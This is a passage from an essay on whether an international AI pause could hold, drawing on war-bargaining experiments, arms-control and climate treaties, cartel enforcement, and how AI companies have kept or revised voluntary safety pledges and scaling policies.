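In real disputes, private information and commitment problems often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a war. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) separated them. Two players, told to imagine that they were national leaders, bargained over 10 points worth 50 cents each. War divided the points according to strength, with 5 each in the first stage and 7 for player A and 3 for the other in the second, and then took 2 points from each side.

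In one condition, the computer held A to its first demand. In the other, A could raise the demand after B had agreed to it and become weaker. A could then claim 9 points and leave B with 1, because B would get no more by fighting at that stage. B should foresee this and fight in the first stage, when fighting would earn it 3 points. Quek found that the lack of enforcement sharply increased conflict. A taste for gambling cannot explain the result, because war divided the prize without a lottery.

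Hiding each side's cost of war from the other made no significant difference when power was shifting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because private information had little opportunity to cause a war in this game and could still do so in others. Without enforcement, the theory predicts war whether or not the costs are secret. With enforcement, if A knew only that B's cost was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, A would do best by demanding 6 or 7 points. B's cost was actually 2, according to the instructions in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, so B would have had no reason to refuse either demand.

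Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, also randomly assigned the conditions for a commitment problem. Historical cases don't provide a randomized comparison, because states that faced large power shifts also differed from other states in many other ways.

### Promises, talk and the cost of fighting

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran seven versions of a simpler game with 470 students in Nanjing. A rising player proposes how to split 10 tokens with a declining player in the first stage and 10 more in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of being attacked cannot be a motive for fighting. A fight at either stage cancels any earlier split. Each player then loses 5 tokens, and the winner gets all 20. In the baseline, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and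 a 30% chance in the second.

To find out when the theory predicts war, count the tokens in each stage as 1. Let *P* be the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and *C* the cost of fighting to each side. Fighting at once is worth 2*P* − *C* to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 1 in the first stage. It will offer nothing in the second, because a declining player who already has 1 would lose by fighting from a weak position. War therefore follows if

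2*P* − *C* > 1

In the baseline, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning and 2*P* − *C* is 1.1. Fighting is therefore worth 11 tokens, more than the best credible offer of 10, and the prediction is certain war. If the chance of winning is 70% instead, fighting is worth 9 tokens and the prediction is certain peace.

| Version of the game | Value of fighting at once (tokens) | Prediction | Fought in first stage | Fought after being offered all 10 tokens |
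|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 70% chance of winning | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding second offer | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Chat before each round | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Changing the chance of winning should have changed the rate of fighting by 100 percentage points, but changed it by less than 16. But the baseline was a severe test. A declining player offered all 10 tokens could keep them or take a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. The gamble is worth only one token more on average, so a cautious person might well decline it. Ten tokens is also exactly half of the total, which makes the offer look fair. When fighting cost only 1 token, it was worth 5 tokens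 more on average than the best offer, and most players fought despite the risk and the apparent fairness of the offer.

A sense of fairness caused some fights and prevented others. When fighting cost 9 tokens, any offer above 7 should have been enough to prevent a fight, but declining players often fought unless they were offered 10. Rising players learned to offer that much, and fighting almost disappeared in later rounds. Similarly, a government that found the terms of an AI agreement insulting might reject it, even if the agreement would leave it better off than a race.

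Binding promises helped less than the theory implies. When the computer enforced the second offer, fighting fell only from 56.6% to 44.3%. In 42% of cases the rising player promised less than 11 tokens in total, which was not enough to make peace worthwhile, and 60% of those offers led to a fight. Even when the total was 11 or more, 32% of offers led to a fight. In theory, the rising player should have gained most from binding promises, with its average payoff rising from −1 to 9. It actually earned 3.6 tokens a round, compared with 3.7 in the baseline, while the declining player's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising power that expected a similar result would have little reason to bind itself.

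Conversation reduced fighting more than binding promises did, although in theory it should have had no effect. In the baseline, the rising player already announced what it planned to offer in the second stage, but it could change its mind, and declining players ignored the announcement. Two minutes of free conversation before each round halved the fighting. Pairs who chatted often agreed to split all 20 tokens equally, giving the declining player either 10 and then nothing or 5 in each stage. Declining players refused a first offer of 5 only 31% of the time, compared with 66% in the baseline, even though they had only the other player's word that more would follow. Abbink and colleagues take this as evidence that diplomacy can help, but only to a limited extent. More than a quarter of the rounds still ended in an early fight.

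Playing the same partner in all 20 rounds also reduced fighting, which seems to contradict Tingley's finding that a longer future increases it. The results probably differ because power shifts only once in Tingley's game and never shifts back. In Abbink and colleagues' game, each round begins with a new power shift, so a declining player who feels cheated can retaliate in the next round from a position of strength. An AI race that gave one country a lasting lead would be more like Tingley's game, so past dealings between the two governments would offer less protection. Those dealings could even do harm, since pairs who had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again.

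### Accepting a loss without enforcement

Powell argued that a coin toss cannot settle a dispute over an indivisible prize if the loser is still able to fight. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* with 198 students at an American university. The same pairs competed 30 times for a prize worth $1. They could toss a coin for it, but if either player rejected the result, both had to spend money on a contest in which each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's total spending. A rational player can expect to make 25 cents from the contest, so the loser of the toss should always reject the result.

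Many players who lost the coin toss accepted the result. The toss prevented 54% of contests when the researchers required it, 41% when players could choose whether to toss, and only 20% when choosing to toss cost each player 5 cents. The fee reduced the share of pairs who tossed the coin from 71% to 26%. But both players accepted the result 76% of the time when they had paid for the toss, compared with 58% when it was free.

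An entry fee thus seems to select people who intend to keep their word, and it may also reassure each person that the other intends to do so. Requiring countries to open some data centres to inspectors before joining AI talks might have both effects. It might also exclude governments that would have complied with an agreement but were unwilling to accept inspections before knowing whether there would be one.

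The students had a reason to accept losing a toss. They met the same partner up to 30 times, so the loser could expect to win about half of the later tosses, as long as the custom survived. Rival governments might lack that reason, because a toss to decide which country built superintelligence first would not be repeated.

Paying the other side to keep the peace has had similar results in experiments. In *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) let one player offer the other money to avoid a contest. In theory, if acceptance is binding, the first player will offer a settlement strongly in its own favour and the second will accept it. If acceptance is not binding, the first player should offer nothing and the two should always fight. Binding payments reduced conflict, but recipients refused 30% of them, even though the offers were more equal than predicted.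 Non-binding payments also left the players better off, though by less than binding ones. This suggests that guaranteeing a lagging country a share of the benefits would help win it over to an AI agreement, but might not be enough by itself.

### Growing and shrinking stakes

A power shift may be easier to survive if there is more to share each year. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 296 students in Jinan, China, who played in fixed pairs for 21 periods. Player A's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps, while B's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each period, the pair split a sum of tokens equally unless one player challenged. A challenge destroyed 10% of the sum, divided the rest in proportion to strength and cost the challenger another 1%.

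A player of strength *s* gains by challenging if 0.9*s* − 0.01 is more than 0.5, which means *s* must be above about 0.57. B should therefore challenge in the first eight periods and A in the last eight, so conflict should occur in 16 of the 21 periods, or 76.2%. The prediction is the same whether the sum stays at 20,000 tokens, grows from 10,000 to 30,000 or shrinks from 30,000 to 10,000.

The students were in conflict 73.7% of the time when the stakes shrank, 67.8% when they stayed constant and 58.4% when they grew. Only the last figure was clearly below the prediction. The gap between shrinking and growing stakes was there from the first period, when 83% of B players challenged in the first case and 56% in the second. Pairs that began with a conflict were in conflict for 78% of the remaining periods, compared with 38% for pairs that began peacefully. That difference may reflect the kind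 of people in each pair as well as the effect of a peaceful start.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that B holds back in the hope that A will return the favour later. This is a good bargain for B when the stakes grow, because B gives up a gain while the sum is small and hopes to be spared when it is large. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

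A challenge in this game also differs from a preventive war because it gains the challenger some tokens in one period but does not stop the power shift. The result therefore applies more naturally to trade disputes, or to companies undercutting each other, than to an attack on a rival's data centres. Within that limit, the result is a reason to design an AI agreement whose benefits to both sides grow over time, instead of one that offers most of them at the signing.

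In January 2025, Jiang and colleagues also asked 813 Americans how likely tensions between the United States and China were to escalate into conflict within ten years. The average answer was 44.5% if the world economy was declining and 31.6% if it was growing. This shows that the public shares the intuition behind the experiment, but does not test whether it is correct.

### From students to governments

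In 2026, researchers also had AI models play games of this kind, including the scenarios in GT-HarmBench. Such studies can help predict what AI agents will do, but they are weak evidence about governments. A model's training data probably include the theory and many of the experiments, so its choices may only reproduce what people have written about the game. Repeated runs of one model also can't be counted as independent decision-makers, and a model has no voters, generals or investors to satisfy. The results would become more relevant if governments began to rely on such models for advice in a crisis.

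The human experiments support the theory's predictions about what makes fighting more likely. People fight more when power shifts further, when they lose little by fighting and when nobody can enforce a promise. The theory's predictions of how often people fight are much less reliable. People keep many bargains they were predicted to break, and they reject many they were predicted to accept. A negotiator who took these predictions literally would expect too little from unenforced promises and too much from enforced ones.

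The stakes were small, so it is hard to say how far these departures would carry over to governments. In Abbink and colleagues' baseline, a declining player who turned down 10 tokens to fight could expect to gain one token, worth about three US cents. Many people will forgo three cents to be fair or to avoid a gamble, which is weak evidence of what a government would forgo if it feared for its survival. Quek argued that people may be less trusting when a broken promise could lead to deaths, in which case the laboratory understates the commitment problem. But a real war would also be far more destructive, and costly fighting came closest to eliminating war among the Nanjing participants. These two effects work in opposite directions, and no experiment with affordable prizes can show which is stronger.

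Students may also differ from the people who would negotiate over AI. Tingley saw no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way, but thought people with more experience of power shifts might behave more as the theory predicts. Students decide alone and bear the results themselves, which political leaders seldom do.

For an AI pause, the most important thing these experiments leave out is secrecy. In the games about power shifts, each player saw what the other had done, so nobody had to decide whether an ambiguous signal was a breach or a false alarm. The experiments therefore don't show how much verification people would need before trusting that a rival had stopped.

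## What past treaties and cartels show about keeping agreements

In real arms control, unlike in the laboratory games, each side can hide what it is building and must decide how much to let the other see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this decision explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. The world spent about 2.2% of its economic output on militaries in 2016. Rivals could in principle settle their disputes on the same terms without that expense, but they have nearly always armed without agreed limits.

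Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove the other side's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States seldom allow this, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about the permitted ones, including where they are and how to destroy them. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the other side would rather attack.

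To see how these requirements can conflict, suppose that A inspects B and that a deal is worth 5 to each. If B cheats, it gets 8 if the inspectors miss it and 3 if they catch it. Let *t* be the chance that they catch it. B complies if

8(1 − *t*) + 3*t* ≤ 5

and so if *t* is at least 0.6. But what the inspectors learn also helps A to fight. Suppose attacking B is worth 3 + 2.5*t* to A. A then keeps the deal if *t* is at most 0.8, so any value between 0.6 and 0.8 works. If attacking is worth 3 + 4.5*t*, A keeps the deal only if *t* is at most 0.44, and no level of inspection is enough for A and safe for B. Better terms for one side wouldn't help. Even with perfect inspection, A would need 7.5 and B would need 3, and there is only 10 to divide.

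In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A inspects state B to check that it isn't arming. If inspections gave A no military advantage, some deal would be possible however fast B could arm. B could allow perfect inspection, so A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal. B's ability to arm quickly prevents a deal only when inspections are imperfect, and governments often keep them imperfect on purpose.

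### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft limits were harder to verify because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as the Allies had shown when they supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. But Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

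Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between proving he had disarmed and protecting himself. That seems too strong, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have invaded anyway.

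The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked. A power meter that shows only whether a data centre is training a model would be a similar solution.

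Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this does not mean the conflict caused that spending. They also judged its severity largely from what officials said at the time, and an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could still have objected that inspectors might be spies.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

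Researchers can't tell whether a treaty changed behavior just by comparing countries that joined with those that stayed out. Suppose 100 governments consider a ban on some practice, and 60 have already given it up. If those 60 join and the other 40 don't, every member will comply and no outsider will, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Comparing each country before and after it joined is better, but a government may join just when it was about to change its behavior anyway.

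*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) is the largest attempt to combine such studies. Its lead author explained for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found only 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, although more than 250,000 treaties exist. A statistical analysis of the 82 best studies found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their goals.

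Governments that join treaties they already meant to keep make treaties look more effective than they are, so this can't explain why the team found so little effect. But selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments tend to write treaties about problems that are getting worse, and a government with a poor record may join one to look respectable. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports the finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. That finding may partly reflect which countries joined and when.

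Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties in the other fields more effective, which supports the game theorists. But the treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments and the public regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. An average over hundreds of treaties on different subjects is also a weak guide to an AI agreement between two rivals. Individual cases show more about how enforcement works.

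### Five agreements with different enforcement

| Agreement | Temptation to cheat | Monitoring | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START treaties (1991, 2010) | A small gain while each side had thousands of warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, inspectors | The other side's own build-up | Limits largely kept, but the last treaty expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Sole possession of a banned weapon | No inspections | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | Large secret Soviet programme |
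| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Continued use of cheap refrigerants | National reports, independent air samples | Trade restrictions | Almost complete phase-out |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Cheap fossil fuels | Reviewed national inventories | A deeper cut in the next period | Canada left and global emissions rose |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Cheap fossil fuels | Reviewed national reports | None | Nearly every country joined and emissions kept rising |

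**Strategic arms.** In 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if it would detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Inspectors could therefore miss a few hidden missiles, which would hardly matter between countries with thousands. Coe and Vaynman note that, for the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. An AI agreement that left both sides with capable systems might likewise be easier to police than one that left them with none.

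The standard worked well in at least one case. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction in Siberia that breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. It was years from completion, so the United States could protest without an immediate military response. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The standard worked less well when Russia breached the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile.

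NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The missile case fits this description, and the radar case partly does. Most models of a pause assume that a government restarts its own programme soon after it discovers cheating, but faster detection is of little use if that decision takes five years.

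The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

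It did not lead to a new treaty. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in force, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has resisted, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) links its reluctance to its much smaller arsenal. Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the leaders of all three countries had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That is a statement of intent, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals.

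New START ended because it had a fixed expiry date, relations collapsed during the war in Ukraine, and the parties then disagreed about what should replace it and who should take part. None of these problems involved secret cheating, so better verification would not have solved them.

**Biological weapons.** The United States had given up its biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The Soviet Union also signed, but then expanded its programme through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president,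 Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

For nearly two decades, a huge programme escaped penalty because its laboratories looked much like those that made vaccines. In the 1990s, governments negotiated over adding inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations but could expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. This is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, and AI companies with valuable algorithms would have similar worries.

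**The ozone layer.** The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. *Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

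In Barrett's theory, large treaties fail when the remaining members would rather keep complying than punish a country that leaves. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions let members punish a country without damaging the ozone layer again themselves. Violations could also be detected without a country's cooperation. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

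It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. The United States also expected to gain from its own cuts even if no other country made any. Threatening to cut off chips may therefore not bring a reluctant country into an AI agreement just as easily.

Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its emissions target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30% in the next period. Canada was going to miss its target, so it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it avoided the penalty. Russia met its target easily because its industry had collapsed after the base year of 1990. Both countries followed the rules, but the protocol had little effect on their emissions.

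The Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Global emissions have kept rising, though they might have risen faster without the agreement. Cutting emissions was expensive, and countries faced few consequences for breaking or leaving an agreement. Poor monitoring was not the main problem, since governments could measure one another's emissions fairly well under both agreements.

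### Japan and the closing window

Japan kept to the interwar naval treaties for more than a decade, then withdrew openly in the mid-1930s. The other signatories could count its battleships, but monitoring could not stop it from leaving. The arms race that followed exhausted Japan's economy, and in December 1941 it attacked the United States, which had far greater industrial power.

Quek, whose experiment separated commitment problems from private information, also studied records of the Japanese leadership's formal meetings from July to December 1941. In July, the leaders accepted that they might have to fight the United States but discussed no specific plan to attack it. An American oil embargo began on 1 August. At the imperial conference in September, the prime minister and the next two speakers warned that Japan was growing weaker. An official calculated that its liquid fuel would run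 out by the following summer. Papers prepared for the conference predicted that if Japan made concessions to keep the peace, a stronger United States would demand more.

This is almost exactly the reasoning in Fearon's model of preventive war. Quek compared records of what the same body of leaders said before and after the embargo, so the change in them is better evidence than a few well-chosen quotations.

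Quek found that Japan's leaders cared about how fast the country was losing power, which the two-stage model had left out, as well as how much it would lose. The expected decline also led them to set a deadline for war, which left little time for diplomacy. In November, the foreign minister said there was hardly any room left to negotiate. Quek then tested the effect of a deadline on 35 pairs of players. When the power shift came after 30 seconds, 88% of them fought, compared with 56% when it came after 60 seconds. But the result did not hold up when Quek substituted later rounds from one of the sessions, so it is only suggestive.

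The commitment problem only partly explains the war. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record attributes the war to Japanese aggression in East Asia and to miscalculation by both governments. By autumn 1941, Japan's alternatives to war were economic suffocation or surrendering its empire on the Asian mainland. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so it was not an outside shock like one imposed in an experiment.

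The oil embargo shows the danger of using a blockade to force a rival into an agreement. An export control can strengthen a government's bargaining position, as in the compute example, but a rival that doubts that concessions will end the pressure may attack before its own position weakens. Controls on AI chips differ from the embargo in that China can make some chips itself, and nuclear weapons would make a war far more dangerous for both countries. Still, a government that uses such controls as leverage should be able to say which concessions would end them, and make its promise to lift them believable.

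### How cartels police themselves

Members of an illegal cartel can't sue a member that cheats, so cartels are a useful test of whether companies can keep an agreement without courts to enforce it. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, half lasted at least seven years, and fewer than a tenth broke up within two.

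Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied, sometimes because a member had confessed in return for leniency. The researchers identified cheating as the main cause of the breakup in only six cases. In many others, members cheated a little for years and the cartel survived.

About 80% of the cartels exchanged information on sales, production and prices. Some used auditors, and several sent their figures to a company in Zurich that returned only the totals. The same proportion divided up customers or territories, which made cheating easier to notice. A third had a rule for correcting differences between each member's quota and its actual sales. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, members that sold too much had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to collapse on their own.

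Almost all the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19% carried it out, and those were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the collapse, since members often retaliated when they already disagreed about basic terms. The finding still suggests that an AI agreement should have a routine way to deal with small breaches. For example, a developer that exceeded its compute allowance could give up the same amount from its next quarter's allowance, without anyone having to decide whether the breach was deliberate.

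The evidence also supported the theory's prediction about impatient companies. Cartels were more likely to collapse if one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Market interest rates made no difference in this sample, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow of more than 500 American cartels, found more breakups when real interest rates were high. An AI developer that depends on constant new investment could be a similarly unreliable partner.

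The cartels had between two and 35 members, and the number of members had no significant effect. Companies outside a cartel could be a greater threat to it. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the vitamin B6 cartel ended soon afterwards.

These figures come from cartels that the authorities caught. The average could be too high if very short-lived cartels escaped notice, or too low if some of the most durable are still secret. Cartel members also earn higher profits every month, whereas much of the benefit of a pause in AI development would be avoiding a disaster. A firm that cheats on a cartel usually wins a few customers, which its partners can tolerate, but the other parties to a pause could not tolerate cheating that gave one developer a permanent lead.

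### How an AI agreement compares

Agreements that held tended to have few important parties and to cover assets that outsiders could see. A party that broke the agreement usually had to wait a long time to benefit, and everyone would have been worse off if it had failed. An AI agreement would have these advantages only in part.

The United States and China could form the core of an agreement, but having few members matters less than how soon an outsider could replace what the members had given up. Nearly 200 countries joined the Montreal Protocol, and large cartels lasted about as well as small ones. The members could ignore outsiders for a while if replacement would take years, but if it would take months, they would need a way to bring outsiders in, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

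A large data centre is like a battleship, since it is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The computing done inside it is more like interwar aviation, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Research on algorithms is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could pass for legitimate work. The record therefore favours limits on chips and data centres over limits on research. Under the naval treaties, however, governments spent less on large warships but kept building other weapons. Limits on chips would probably also shift investment, by giving developers more reason to work on better algorithms.

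AI compares worst with past agreements on breakout time, which is how long the other side has to respond to a breach. The Siberian radar was still unfinished years after its discovery. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the other side has 12 months at first and less as time goes on. Few of the governments in these cases detected a breach, agreed on what it meant and acted on it that quickly.

A disaster from uncontrolled AI could harm every country, but a shared danger was not enough to make governments comply with the biological weapons or climate agreements. The Montreal Protocol also addressed a shared danger, but it had the advantages of fairly cheap substitutes and broad acceptance of the science. Governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and giving up its economic and military benefits could be a far greater sacrifice for them than giving up a refrigerant.

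These features tend to occur together, so a handful of cases can't show which matters most. The success of the battleship treaties also doesn't show how well a treaty on aircraft would have worked, because governments tend to sign the treaties they expect to be able to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention is unusually informative because governments signed it even though they couldn't check compliance. As far as anyone knows, the United States kept it, while the Soviet Union broke it almost from the start.

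## How AI companies have kept and changed their pledges

AI companies have made promises that outsiders can only partly check. In July 2023, seven of them agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments about testing, security and openness with the public. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, so the companies' later conduct is evidence of how well unenforced promises last in this industry.

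### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

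The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did best where they had their own reasons to act or where anyone could see the result. All 16 had published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The eight that made audio or images averaged 83.9% for marking such content as AI-generated.

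The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

This is roughly what game theory predicts for promises without penalties. However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its pledge. Describing security defences in detail might help thieves, so some companies that scored zero may have kept their pledges without disclosing it. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

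High scores are just as hard to interpret. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their compliance has the weakness that Downs and his co-authors saw in treaties, where states often promise little more than they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish an account of what they changed because of a commitment, for example six months after making it.

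At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise came closer to a pause than their earlier pledges. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding American rules ensured the developers would follow through.

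*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. But a framework can commit a company to very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this is true of OpenAI's framework, one of the twelve. The number of published frameworks is therefore poor evidence that any of these companies would stop development.

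### Promises to stop

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. It committed to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models whenever it could not take the required precautions. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stressed that the company was acting unilaterally.

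Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the grounds that rivals' models might be just as dangerous. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that doing so could start a "race to the bottom". But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

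Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model needed better security than the company had. But under a footnote, Anthropic now "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

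In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the unilateral promise altogether. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called this the policy's most significant update yet. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

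OpenAI has kept a rule on stopping development but has made its other requirements depend partly on rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to stop developing a model if its risk remained at the top level, "critical", after safeguards were in place. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

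OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

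Google DeepMind (2025) similarly described securing AI systems as a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". If equally capable public models have few safeguards, the company may count that in favour of releasing its own, since one more such model probably adds little risk. It may also judge its security adequate because it matches that of similar models.

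If a model could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, so it could continue developing the model without them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's 2026 version, concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

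### A broken promise or a sensible condition

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. Anthropic presented the policy change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

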